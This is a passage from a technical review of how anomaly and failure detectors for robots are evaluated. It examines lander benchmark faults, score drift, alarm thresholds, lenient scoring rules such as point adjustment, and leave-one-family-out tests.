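The delay fault replaces each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed reading comes from a normal flight, so a detector that scores readings individually cannot distinguish them from normal ones. In Mittag and colleagues' follow-up on the lander, the density estimate, the autoencoder and Mahalanobis distance all had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.51. A window of delayed readings is usually a genuine window too, because the sequence breaks only once, when the delay begins and the readings jump back a few steps. Time-series features reached an AUROC of only 0.514.

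PEDM can sometimes also detect a delay by comparing the readings with the engine commands, which are recorded without delay. Suppose the policy fires the main engine now but fired nothing eight steps ago. PEDM predicts an upward push, but with an eight-step delay the next reading shows the lander coasting. If the policy gave the same command at both moments, the delayed reading matches the current command and there is no error to detect. This probably explains why PEDM does only slightly better than chance on delays.

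The fault with the lowest score scales up the lander's motion only at steps when the policy commands the main engine. At all other steps the physics is normal, yet the benchmark counts every step after the fault's onset as abnormal. That alone can hold the AUROC down. Suppose the fault is visible in a share f of those steps. A detector that ranked these steps above every clean step, and was at chance on the rest, would have an AUROC of

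f + (1 − f)/2.

With f at 27%, this comes to about 0.636, the same as PEDM's result. A detector can therefore have a low AUROC over time steps and still detect a fault that comes and goes almost perfectly. An operator needs only one alarm per run, and such a detector could supply it. PEDM's average delay of 334 steps, however, means that its alarm was of no use in any of the 20 runs.

### One fault at five strengths

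The scaled-motion fault multiplies each change in the lander's state by 1 + 1.5σ, where σ is the fault's severity on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1. PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 for this fault comes from a single severity, σ = 0.8. Mittag and colleagues also tested PEDM on weaker versions of it.

| Severity | Motion multiplied by | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56% |
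| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17% |

A detection rate quoted at one severity is thus one point on a steep curve. If Mittag and colleagues had reported only severity 0.1, scaled motion would have looked harder to detect than the one-engine fault does in the main results. Wear usually starts small and grows, so a real fault of this kind would pass through the whole range of severities, and PEDM would detect it worst early on, when there is still time to act. A developer can publish the full curve for a known fault, but nobody can say which curve an unknown fault will follow or how severe it will be.

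Severities also can't be compared between fault families, because they have no common unit. Depending on the family, a severity of 0.8 more than doubles the lander's motion, sets each reading to zero with a probability of 64%, or delays the readings by eight steps. Within a family, a higher severity doesn't guarantee a larger disturbance. In their follow-up, Mittag and colleagues measured how much each fault altered the data before they ran any detector. In four of six environments, the delay's effect fell significantly at some point as they raised its severity. This is probably because many of these simulated robots repeat their movements, so a reading from exactly one stride ago looks much like a current one.

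Which detector performs better can also depend on the severity of the fault. Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER and PEDM on a cart that balances a pole, with noise added to its actions. DEXTER scored higher with minor noise (0.75 to PEDM's 0.66), but PEDM scored much higher with severe noise (0.98 to DEXTER's 0.55). A developer who tested only one of these levels could confidently prefer the wrong detector.

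### A high score with nothing wrong

Mittag and colleagues also ran their detectors on fault-free flights but labelled the last two thirds of each flight as faulty. A sound measurement should give an AUROC of about 0.5. Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812. PEDM, ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance, time-series features and CUSUM scored between 0.63 and 0.68, while the density estimate scored 0.376.

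Detector scores drift during normal operation. A lander moves differently high above the ground than at touchdown, and prediction errors change with the phase of the flight. Researchers have commonly compared scores after a fault with scores before it in the same run, so a score that rises only with time can look like it detects the fault. Elapsed time alone would have a perfect AUROC of 1, because every time step after the fault is later than every step before it. The density estimate's scores tend to fall during a fault-free flight, so the same comparison would understate its ability to detect faults.

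Comparing scores at matched times corrects for this. Mittag and colleagues took the normal scores from a clean run with the same seed, over the same time steps as the faulty ones. The clock's AUROC then drops to 0.5. Averaged over the nine faults, Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so drift accounted for nearly all of its apparent skill. PEDM fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. Subtracting the drift would not have worked as well. PEDM's clean-run score exceeds chance by 0.175, and taking that from 0.935 leaves 0.76, well below the matched-time figure of 0.874. All the benchmark's AUROCs given earlier use matched times.

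Drift can also distort comparisons between designs. In a pilot that used one policy and made comparisons within each run, detectors that took the robot's actions into account appeared to score 0.09 higher in AUROC than those that used only its readings. When Mittag and colleagues switched to matched times and ten policies per environment, the gain for their own design shrank to 0.010. Eight of the fifteen detectors in that study, including PEDM and the new design, distinguished early from late parts of clean runs.

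Danesh and Fern compared scores before and after the fault within a run, as did Nasvytis and colleagues, so some of their figures may contain the same error. Holding out a fault family does not prevent this error, because time passes in those runs too.

### High AUROC, silent alarm

PEDM had the best average AUROC in the lander tests but was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps, counting runs without an alarm as 334. On the scaled motion fault, its AUROC was 0.927 and its average delay was 297 steps. Time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC on that fault, 0.899, but raised the alarm after 27 steps.

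The difference comes from the threshold. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in a held-back set of clean data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. Suppose clean scores are usually close to 1, but a hard touchdown in that set produced a score of 10, which became the threshold. A fault that holds the score at 5 would give an AUROC near 1, because 5 is higher than almost every clean score, but it would never set off the alarm.

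Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues set thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean scores, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. However, the mix of faults was easier, and about 5% of clean time steps set off the alarm at the new threshold. At that rate, even a detector that ignored the fault would soon raise an alarm, which makes the 12.5-step delay less impressive.

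Some of the fast alarms in the original benchmark look like false alarms that happened to come after the fault. CUSUM responded fastest to the one-engine fault, after 146 steps on average, but its AUROC there was 0.470, slightly worse than chance. Time-series features were fastest on delayed readings, at 73 steps, with an AUROC of 0.533. A detection delay means little without the false alarm rate on clean runs.

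### Beyond one lander

If a detector that averages 0.874 never gives a useful alarm for a plausible fault in a toy lander simulator with eight readings, a high average over known faults doesn't guarantee detection of the next one. Researchers can also use the simulator to trace a miss to its cause, as with the delayed readings. They can't use it to estimate a detection rate for a warehouse robot, because the benchmark has one policy and no cameras, and each fault occurs alone and begins at a fixed step. The in-flight faults are also rough substitutes for real ones, since scaling every change in the lander's state only loosely resembles adding weight or wearing out a joint.

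Mittag and colleagues predicted which detector would do best on which fault, and many of their predictions were right. The density estimate did well when a fault pushed the readings into unusual ranges, and PEDM did well when the dynamics changed. But they expected CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations, to suit gradual changes, and it performed far worse than the best detector. They had programmed these faults themselves, in a simulator they knew well, so predictions about faults that nobody has described should be trusted less.

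The follow-up widened the test to six environments, including simulated walking robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Mittag and colleagues chose the severities without seeing any detector's results, and dropped a fault from an environment if they couldn't control the size of its effect. This was a sound precaution, but only four faults worked in all six environments: noise, zeroed readings, shifted readings and stuck actuators. Detectors had caught the first three almost perfectly on the lander. The researchers dropped the two hardest faults, delays and faults tied to one action, from four environments each. The averages, 0.958 for the best new detector and 0.917 for PEDM, therefore cover only the four faults used in all six environments.

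Results for the remaining faults varied considerably between environments. PEDM had the highest AUROC for delayed readings on the lander, at 0.733, but scored 0.540 in Breakout, where a version of DEXTER led with 0.720. For scaled motion, PEDM reached 0.948 on a two-link pendulum and 0.727 in Breakout. For faults tied to one action, the best AUROC on the pendulum was 0.645, but two of the new detectors scored about 0.90 in Breakout. So even with a known fault, a developer can't assume that detectors will perform as well on one machine as they did on another.

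In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading of such benchmarks. Their detector replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics per sensor with two: the average reading over a recent window, and how closely the latest reading resembles the others in that window. It matched or beat rival detectors on the standard tests, improving accuracy by about five percentage points on average while using roughly one six-hundredth of the computation. They conclude that many kinds of anomaly affect a robot's readings in related ways. If so, a detector's success on several unfamiliar faults would be evidence that it can catch the next one.

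However, this conclusion may partly depend on the tests, which mostly add noise, alter physical constants or interfere with the robot's actions. A delayed window is usually a genuine window from a few steps earlier, so both of DEEDEE's statistics would have ordinary values. There is therefore little reason to expect it to catch the delays that most other detectors miss. Developers may also be tempted to tune their detectors to published fault lists. Mittag and colleagues raise this concern about their own benchmark and recommend held-out fault families as the best defence.

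## How the scoring rule changes the reported detection rate

Holding out a family of faults keeps it from influencing the detector, but the detection rate still depends on what researchers count as a detection. Haider and colleagues scored three detectors in two ways on the same runs of their box-carrying arm. When scored on detecting that something had changed, each detector had an average AUROC of about 0.90. When scored on raising the alarm in time to prevent a dropped box, they had average detection rates of 52%, 55% and 65%, with false alarm rates between 81% and 85%. An AUROC isn't a detection rate, so these figures can't be compared directly. But the scoring method also affects which disturbances appear hard to detect.

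### Disturbed, failed or dropped

The arm made 100 runs with each of five disturbances. The box was twice as large in every dimension, twenty times heavier, replaced by a sphere, placed near the edge of the table, or sliding sideways at 25 centimetres per second. The three detectors were a nearest-reading detector, PEDM, and an LSTM (a neural network that predicts the next few readings from a memory of earlier ones).

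These 500 runs contain 500, 215, 198 or 151 positive cases, depending on the definition. All 500 were disturbed, and in 215 the policy failed to deliver the box. In 198 the box dropped dangerously, meaning it fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. In 151 of those, stopping the arm early enough would have prevented the drop.

Failed deliveries and dangerous drops often don't coincide. The arm failed to deliver the heavy box in 18 runs but dropped it dangerously in 30, so in at least 12 runs it dropped the box and still delivered it. With the big box, it failed in 86 runs and dropped the box dangerously in 52, so at least 34 failures involved no dangerous drop. A detector that perfectly predicted failed deliveries would miss the dangerous drops that ended in delivery and sound the alarm for failures that involved no such drop. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026)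 draw a related distinction in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* for programs that locate people and objects in images. Recognising that an image is unfamiliar doesn't directly predict that the program will miss a pedestrian in it.

For their first scoring, Haider and colleagues labelled every time step of a disturbed run as abnormal and every step of an undisturbed run as normal. The abnormal steps therefore include those before the gripper touches a heavy box, when the readings cannot reveal its weight, and those after a drop, when an alarm is too late. With the sphere, all three detectors had AUROCs of 0.97 or 0.98, but the nearest-reading detector and the LSTM often raised the alarm only after the sphere had fallen. A sphere lying on the floor is easy to recognise as abnormal, so those steps probably raised the AUROC.

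### Finding the last preventable moment

Haider and colleagues replayed every run with a dangerous drop to find out how early an alarm had to come. Their simulator is deterministic, so the same starting conditions and policy reproduce a run exactly. They let the policy control the arm until one step before the drop, then stopped all the motors and checked whether the box still fell. If it did, they replayed the run and stopped the arm one step earlier, repeating this until stopping prevented the drop. An alarm before that step counted as a hit, and a later alarm or no alarm counted as a miss.

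The average deadline was about 10 steps before the drop for a box near the table's edge and about 20 steps for the sliding box. The table gives the results for PEDM.

| Disturbance | AUROC for noticing it | Failed runs | Runs with a drop | Preventable drops | Drops with an alarm in time | Alarms in runs without a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 0.99 | 86 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavy box | 0.78 | 18 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
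| Sphere | 0.98 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 0.77 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Sliding box | 0.98 | 56 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

Stopping the arm an average of 19 steps ahead could have prevented all 30 drops of the heavy box. PEDM gave a timely alarm in 13 of those runs, the LSTM in 4 and the nearest-reading detector in 3. The nearest-reading detector's result may be no better than luck. A detector that sounded at random on 1% of steps would catch about 10% of the drops if it had ten steps before each deadline, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ is 9.6%. PEDM does better because it predicts how the box should respond to a lift. But it also raised an alarm in 39 of the 70 heavy-box runs without a dangerous drop, so its alarm was weak evidence that a drop was coming. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PEDM, because a hit had to come before the deadline while a false alarm could come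 at any point.

The sliding box's motion shows up early in the readings, and PEDM's AUROC was 0.98. But stopping the arm prevented only 27 of the 68 drops, presumably because a box that keeps sliding goes over the edge of the table whether or not the arm is moving. The published detection rates correspond to whole numbers of runs only if the unpreventable drops count as misses, so no detector could have scored above 27/68, or 40%. PEDM's detection rate of 29% amounts to 20 runs, which is 74% of the preventable drops.

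PEDM's published detection rate was lower for the sliding box than for the heavy one, but among preventable drops it detected 74% with the sliding box and 43% with the heavy one. The sliding box's low published rate mostly reflects the fallback, which was to freeze the arm. If the arm had caught the box instead, more of the drops would have been preventable, and PEDM's detection rate could have risen with no change to PEDM. Deadlines found by replay also apply to only one fallback. Finding them requires a simulator, because a physical arm can't repeat a run exactly and stop one step earlier each time.

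The false alarm rates of 81% to 85% are consistent with counting alarms in disturbed runs that had no dangerous drop, so they don't measure how often the detectors raise alarms during normal work. All three detectors raised an alarm in all 32 sliding-box runs without a drop. Those alarms are all false if the detector is meant to predict harm, but all correct if it is meant to detect disturbances. Haider and colleagues conclude that novelty detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific", which is true if the purpose is to predict drops. An operator who wants to know whenever a box starts sliding would find these alarms useful. Some detectors built to tolerate benign shifts would not meet that operator's needs.

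### Full credit for a single hit

Research on time-series anomaly detection, which looks for abnormal stretches in recorded sensor data, has often used a much more lenient rule called "point adjustment". If the alarm sounds at any step of an abnormal stretch, the rule counts every step of that stretch as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that one alert during a continuous fault might be enough for a timely reaction. That is reasonable, but the rule can inflate the detection rate by counting one alert as hundreds of correctly detected steps.

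Suppose a detector ignores its sensors and raises an alarm at random on 1% of steps. It monitors runs of 500 steps in which the last 334 are faulty, as in the lander tests. The chance that it hits the faulty stretch at least once is

1 − 0.99³³⁴ ≈ 96.5%.

Studies of this kind usually report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

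Without point adjustment, the random detector catches 1% of faulty steps and has an F1 of about 0.02. Point adjustment credits it with an average of 322 faulty steps per run, against fewer than two false alarms, which raises its precision above 99% and its F1 to 0.98.

Point adjustment treats correct and false alarms unequally, since one lucky alarm during a fault counts as 334 correct steps and a false alarm counts as only one wrong step. The random detector would also sound at least once in 96.5% of clean 334-step stretches, so its alarm gives no information about whether a fault is present. Requiring only one alarm per fault is harmless if one alarm in a clean stretch of the same length makes the whole stretch count as a false alarm.

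*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores could rival the best published methods under point adjustment. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced the effect with artificial labels, on which random scores reached an F1 of 0.891. Point adjustment also raises the scores of detectors with some skill. In one illustration in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series*, a detector's F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.85 with the same alarms.

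The rule rewards late alarms as well as lucky ones. An alarm on the last step of a fault earns credit for all the steps before it, including any at which the robot could still have avoided harm. Haider and colleagues' deadline would count the same alarm as a miss. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a stricter variant that gives credit only if an alarm comes within the first k steps of the anomaly. With k at 10, the random detector's chance of a hit falls from 96.5% to 9.6%. Another variant requires the alarm to cover a minimum share of the anomaly. In Lyu's check, this cut the F1 of random scores from about 0.9 to 0.28, and to 0.18 with a stricter requirement. However, it would also penalise a detector that gave one prompt, correct alarm and then stopped signalling, even though one alarm may be all a robot with an automatic stop needs.

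*TimeSeriesBench* (2024) instead counts each abnormal stretch as one event, however long it lasts. If each false alarm also counts as one event, the random detector's F1 in the 500-step example drops from 0.98 to about 0.53. That is still high for a detector that does not use its sensor data, because its detection rate remains 96.5%.

### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

Setting the alarm threshold using the test labels also inflates results. *DAICS* (2020) reports that earlier studies of industrial control systems tuned the threshold at test time, which works with fixed laboratory datasets but is impractical on a running system. *PaAno* (2026) describes such tuning as typically done after the fact and separately for each method. According to Lyu, the standard protocol is to try a range of thresholds and report the one with the highest F1.

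If the threshold is chosen to maximize F1, a detector's F1 is at least that of an alarm that always sounds. In the 500-step example, such an alarm has a precision of 334/500, or 67%, and a detection rate of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.80. Every detector therefore gets at least 0.80 on those runs, even without point adjustment and whatever its score measures. If the fault lasted only 5 of the 500 steps, this minimum would be 0.02. Two studies could therefore report very different F1 scores for equally useless detectors because the faults in one lasted longer.

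Nobody has such labels for an unknown disturbance, and a family that supplies them is no longer held out.

AUROC needs no threshold, but researchers can still inflate it by running a detector several times and reporting the best result. Lyu tested this with random scores on 250 recordings, each containing one anomaly. A single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's AUROC on 4% of the recordings, and the best of 41 attempts did so on 60%. With only one abnormal stretch per recording, the AUROC of random scores varies widely around 0.5, so enough attempts will produce a high one. The area under the precision-recall curve was much harder to inflate. For random scores it stays close to the share of steps that are abnormal, typically 0.34% in these recordings, and even the best of 41 attempts came close to a real detector on only 8% of the recordings.

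### Removing the two advantages

Banerjee and Gupta set out to show how much published performance depends on point adjustment and on thresholds tuned on test labels. They found that with both in place, even untrained methods could match or beat established detectors. Papernotes' summary of their paper describes one such method, AnomalySimpleton. It computes simple statistics, such as the mean, standard deviation and skewness, for one window of training data and for each test window. It raises an alarm when a test window's statistics differ from the training window's by more than a set percentage. A brute-force search on the test set picks the training window and the percentage. The method learns nothing about how the system works, so its success suggests that benchmark scores under these rules can't separate a good detector from a crude one.

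Banerjee and Gupta then compared detectors without point adjustment on their eight benchmarks of unknown unknowns. Six are simulations of drones, an aircraft and insulin delivery. The other two use real recordings, one of a blocked tube in a drug-delivery device and one of epileptic seizures. Their own detector, SPIE-AD, fits equations to each window of readings and raises an alarm when the coefficients differ too much from those in normal windows. It sets its threshold by conformal calibration, so it needs no labelled faults. The summary gives these F1 scores, out of 100, for six of the benchmarks:

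| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| F8Stuck (simulated aircraft) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| UAVSimG (simulated drone) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| UAVEMA (simulated drone) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| AIDCartridge (simulated insulin delivery) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Medtronic (real blocked tube) | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epilepsy (real brain recordings) | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The rival detectors' scores range from respectable to nearly useless, and none was best throughout. The score of the Anomaly Transformer, a neural network, fell the most when point adjustment was removed. On a second aircraft benchmark, it had scored well only because point adjustment gave it full credit for late alarms.

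SPIE-AD's lead is less informative about unforeseen faults than it seems. The method searches for changes in coefficients, and Banerjee and Gupta's definition of an unknown unknown requires such changes, so these benchmarks test it on the kind of change it was designed to find. It also scores more than 20 points lower on the two real datasets than in simulation.

When Banerjee and Gupta also removed the labelled validation data, the precision and detection rates of nearly all the rival detectors fell almost to zero. This shows that those detectors could not operate as published without examples of the faults. Their scores may still have been informative, because a detector with a useful score but a badly placed threshold can also fail to raise any alarms. Determining whether the scores or the thresholds were at fault would require a threshold-free comparison, or a new threshold for each rival,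 set from normal data.

### What a report has to state

Researchers need to describe the test whichever measure they use. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* checks 37 existing measures against a list of desirable properties and proves that none has all of them. It proposes a new measure that has them all, but even an ideal measure's score depends on what the researchers have labelled as abnormal.

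A report therefore has to state whether a positive case is a disturbance, a failure or a preventable harm, and how late an alarm can come and still count. If the target is preventable harm, the report also has to name the fallback and say whether the denominator includes unpreventable cases. It has to specify whether the false alarm rate covers clean runs, disturbed but harmless runs, or both. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends scoring random predictions the same way. This would immediately show how lenient point adjustment is, just as fault-free flights revealed the drift in the lander scores.

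The reported detection rate also depends on where the threshold came from. Haider and colleagues' thresholds came from separate clean runs, so a developer could have set them before seeing any disturbance. *LEAP* (2026) shows how to document the other design choices. Its developers made every design decision on 20 multi-sensor and 48 single-sensor recordings, or on internal validation data, and used the evaluation recordings only for the final results. Robot developers can do the equivalent by listing the disturbance families they looked at before fixing the threshold and the design.

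An average over families also depends on their weights. PEDM's 65% gives the 12 drops near the table's edge the same total weight as the 68 drops of the sliding box. Pooling all 198 drops lowers it to 62%. The nearest-reading detector's rate falls further, from 52% to 45%, because it did best on the family with the fewest drops. PEDM's rate would be about 90% in a warehouse where big boxes caused 80% of the drops and the other four families 5% each, but about 49% if heavy boxes caused the 80%. Publishing the counts for each family lets readers apply their own weights and see which rates are based on few drops. PEDM's 75% near the table's edge, for example, is 9 drops out of 12, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 91%.

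## Leave-one-factor-out tests

The detection rate on a single held-out family depends on which family the researchers pick. If Haider and colleagues had reserved only the big box for their final test, PEDM would have given a timely alarm for 98% of the drops, compared with 29% if they had reserved only the sliding box. In a leave-one-factor-out test, researchers hold out every family in turn, so the result doesn't depend on that choice. Such tests are still rare in robotics, where recent work more often holds out tasks.

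### The procedure

1. List the perturbation families and their severities before running any detector. Put variants of one mechanism in the same family.
2. Set aside every recording that involves one of the families, along with some clean runs for measuring false alarms.
3. Use the remaining recordings to train the candidate detectors, tune their settings, set their thresholds and choose one of them.
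4. Freeze that detector and run it once on the recordings set aside.
5. Put the family back, discard everything learned in steps 3 and 4, and repeat from step 2 with the next family.

Statisticians call each round a fold. Most shortcuts happen in step 3. If a team uses all the families to choose its detector, none of the scores it then reports on those families is a held-out score.

The winning detector can differ from fold to fold, and the team will probably deploy another one, built with all the families of disturbance. The scores therefore measure how well the team's method of building detectors works for a kind of disturbance that was missing from the examples.

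### A worked example with nine faults

The lander scores from OOD-RL-Bench are detailed enough to run this test. Suppose a developer holds out one of the nine faults, picks the detector with the highest average AUROC on the other eight, and looks up its score on the held-out fault.

PEDM ranks first in every fold. It averages 0.874 over all nine faults, and the runner-up, time-series features, averages 0.839, so PEDM's margins over it sum to 0.315. Leaving out one fault could reverse their order only if PEDM's margin on that fault exceeded 0.315, and its largest margin is 0.164, for delayed readings.

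| Fault held out | PEDM's average on the other eight | PEDM's score on the held-out fault |
|---|---|---|
| Motion scaled up only when the main engine fires | 0.904 | 0.636 |
| Readings delayed | 0.896 | 0.697 |
| Motion scaled up gradually | 0.875 | 0.869 |
| All motion scaled up | 0.867 | 0.927 |
| Each of the other five (average) | 0.865 | 0.947 |

The nine held-out scores average 0.874, exactly PEDM's ordinary average. Mittag and colleagues' detectors learn only from clean flights, so leaving out a fault can affect which detector is selected but not the detectors' scores. Here PEDM is selected in every fold, so the nine held-out scores are the same as its nine ordinary scores.

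The spread of the scores is more informative than their average. A developer who expected the next fault to resemble the known ones would have predicted 0.904 for the one-engine fault, the average score of the other faults, but the actual score was 0.636. With n faults, the gap between a held-out score and the average of the others is n/(n − 1) times the distance between that score and the overall average. These gaps sum to zero over all the folds, so the overall average doesn't show that two of the nine predictions were badly wrong.

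Three of the nine faults are variants of one mechanism, and Mittag and colleagues put them in a single dynamics family: scaled motion, gradually scaled motion, and motion scaled only with the main engine. Holding out only the last leaves the other two among the faults used to choose the detector. If the developer holds out all three, PEDM still beats time-series features on the remaining six faults, but only by 0.906 to 0.894. PEDM's average on the three held-out faults is 0.811.

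The grouping also affects a fold unrelated to dynamics. Suppose the seven families are weighted equally, so that the three dynamics faults together count as one family, and the developer holds out delayed readings. Time-series features average 0.927 on the other six families and PEDM averages 0.925, so the developer chooses time-series features. These score 0.533 on delays, little better than chance, while PEDM would have scored 0.697.

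That one change lowers the average over the seven folds to 0.869. Using PEDM on every fold would have averaged 0.892, and using time-series features 0.870, so choosing between them did slightly worse than using either one throughout. An ordinary average over families doesn't include this loss, because it is computed for a detector that has already been chosen.

### How a held-out family leaks back in

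Leaving siblings in the development set is only one way for information about a held-out family to reach the detector.

The policy's own training can also expose the detector to a held-out factor. Developers often vary friction, weight or lighting at random while a policy learns, so that it will tolerate such changes later. If they record the nominal data under the same variation, the detector learns to treat mild changes in friction as normal, and a final test with stronger friction measures how it handles a larger change of a familiar kind. Haider and colleagues trained their arm with the box in varying positions, so the box near the table's edge is an extreme version of a familiar change, while the heavy box is a new kind. This exposure doesn't necessarily improve the detector's results, because a detector that has learned to accept mild friction changes may also overlook serious ones.

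Pretrained networks are harder to check for prior exposure to the held-out factor. Many detectors for camera images use features from a large network that another organisation trained on a huge collection of pictures or robot recordings, which probably includes dim rooms and dirty lenses. In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that estimates a robot's progress and its risk of failure. They state that their "OOD" data are those they excluded from their own training, and that they did not verify whether the foundation model had been trained on them. Using such a network is fair, because the deployed detector will have the same features, and broad pretraining may well help with unforeseen conditions. But a good score on dim lighting, which is common in photographs, is weak evidence of how the detector will handle a condition that hardly anyone has photographed.

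Test and training recordings can also share a source. If researchers make all their disturbed runs by altering the same clean runs, a held-out disturbance appears in scenes and starting positions that are also in the training data.

Design choices made after seeing earlier results are probably the most common leak. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a failure detector that reads only the movements a policy plans. During development, they tried adding the gripper's position and speed. This changed the AUROC by at most 0.03 on tasks from the detector's training data, but on unseen tasks it lowered the AUROC from 0.730 to 0.626 with one policy and from 0.733 to 0.689 with another. They give this as a reason for keeping the inputs compact, then report the final detector's results on unseen tasks from the same benchmarks. Results on those tasks had already helped shape the design,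 even though the tasks were kept out of the training data.

Published results have a similar effect. Anyone who has read that PEDM detects changed dynamics but misses delays can't treat delays as a fresh test of an improved PEDM. The only complete remedy is to test on a perturbation family that nobody on the team has tested before, and each such family works only once.

### Showing a patrolling robot some of its hazards

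These leaks matter most when a detector learns from examples of disturbances. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) came closer than most papers to a leave-one-factor-out test of such a detector on a real robot. The researchers drove a small wheeled robot by remote control along the corridors of office and university buildings and recorded 132,838 camera frames. About 105,000 show tidy, empty corridors. The rest show 16 types of anomaly, most of them staged, including blurred images, puddles, sawdust, screws on the floor, passing people and open doors that should have been closed.

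Their detector compresses each frame to 128 numbers and scores it by how rare such numbers are among normal frames. To make use of known anomalies, Mantegazza and colleagues added a penalty during training, a technique called outlier exposure. For a normal frame with score sₙ and an anomalous frame with score sₐ, the penalty is

max(0, γ + sₙ − sₐ).

They set γ to 100, so the penalty disappears only when the anomalous frame scores at least 100 more than the normal one. A second setting, λ, weights the penalty relative to the original training goal. Using all the training anomalies raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80, and using only 64 anomalous frames raised it to 0.75.

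Those figures come from a test in which training had covered the same types of anomaly. To measure the effect on unfamiliar types, the researchers trained detectors on 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 randomly chosen types, then tested each detector separately on the types in its training data and on the others. Training mainly improved detection of the types it covered. Detection of the others improved only slightly, and only when training covered more than six types, but learning some anomalies didn't make the detector worse at the rest.

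The AUROC over all 16 types kept rising as training covered more of them, which is easy to misread. If w is the share of anomalous test frames that belong to types in the training data, then

AUROC(all) = w · AUROC(shown) + (1 − w) · AUROC(not shown).

Suppose the detector's AUROC is always 0.85 on anomaly types it has trained on and 0.73 on the others, and every type has equally many test frames. The AUROC over all types then rises from 0.74 with one type in training to 0.82 with twelve because more of the test types are familiar, even though the detector is no better at detecting unfamiliar anomalies. Mantegazza and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the two groups separately.

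The paper's text reports 30 runs for each number of types, but the figure's caption reports 10, so the chance variation in the averages is hard to judge. The researchers chose λ and γ after ten trial runs per value but don't say which data they used to compare the values. Their validation set contains only normal frames, so if they compared AUROCs, the anomalies must have come from the training or test set. Types that later counted as unfamiliar could then have influenced the choice of λ and γ, which would tend to make detection of those types look better than it was. The gain on those types was small anyway, so the main conclusion still holds.

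The 16 types also include some that are closely related. A blurred image and a misaligned one are both camera faults, and boxes and screws are both objects on the floor. With random selection, many of the supposedly unfamiliar types closely resembled one used in training, especially when training covered twelve types. This could explain why the improvement appeared only above six types, but confirming it would require a test that held out whole groups of related types.

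### Holding out disturbances on robot arms

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a leave-one-factor-out test in simulation. The test used a world model, which predicts what will happen if a robot carries out a given sequence of movements. This model also predicts a value for how well the attempt will go. It gave values above 0.5 to about 80% of the sequences that actually led to failure, so a failure detector using 0.5 as its threshold would have caught only about a fifth of them.

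The researchers took recordings of successful attempts, altered the movements in six ways and replayed them in the simulator to see which failed. The alterations included gripping too weakly, letting go too early and tilting the wrist. Training on these replays raised the detection rate on new failures from 20% to 70%, but also raised the false alarm rate on successful replays from 31% to 38%.

They then repeated the training without one type of alteration and tested the model on failures of that type. They did this for five types, training two models each time. The table pools their two groups of test failures.

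| Type held out | Failures | Caught by the original model | Caught after training on the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip too weak | 56 | 16 | 36 and 40 |
| Early release | 67 | 19 | 45 and 40 |
| Shaking during contact | 32 | 9 | 14 and 12 |
| Tilted wrist | 57 | 18 | 16 and 16 |
| Slip while carrying | 7 | 5 | 6 and 6 |

Training on other types more than doubled the number of failures caught for weak grips and early releases, but slightly lowered it for tilted wrists. A plausible explanation is that a weak grip and an early release both end with the object leaving the gripper too soon, so holding out one leaves a similar failure in training. A tilted wrist has no such counterpart. When training included tilted wrists, the AUROC for that type rose from 0.41 to 0.72, which suggests that the model could learn to recognise these failures but needed examples. For shaking during contact,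 the AUROC stayed close to 0.5 even with examples, so the weak result may have little to do with holding that type out.

Two limitations make the gains hard to interpret. The training data could still include replays of the same original recordings, altered in other ways. Xu and colleagues also don't give false alarm rates for this test, so some of the gain may come from the model assigning lower values to everything, a problem they warn about. On one group of tasks, their model assigned low values to nearly all the failures but also to 99% of the successes.

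*I-FailSense* (2025) reports much broader transfer. Its developers trained a vision-language model only on cases where the robot did something sensible that didn't match its instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. They then tested it on a dataset in which about 85% of the errors were control failures. The model judged 89% of the cases correctly, compared with 70% for the better of two models built for failure detection. The developers suggest that detecting either kind of error requires checking whether the movement in the images fits the instruction. This is plausible, and pretraining alone can't explain the result because the underlying model did worse than chance before the extra training. However, the result comes from a single split between two kinds of error. Training on control failures and testing on instruction mismatches would show whether the choice of training errors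 was lucky.

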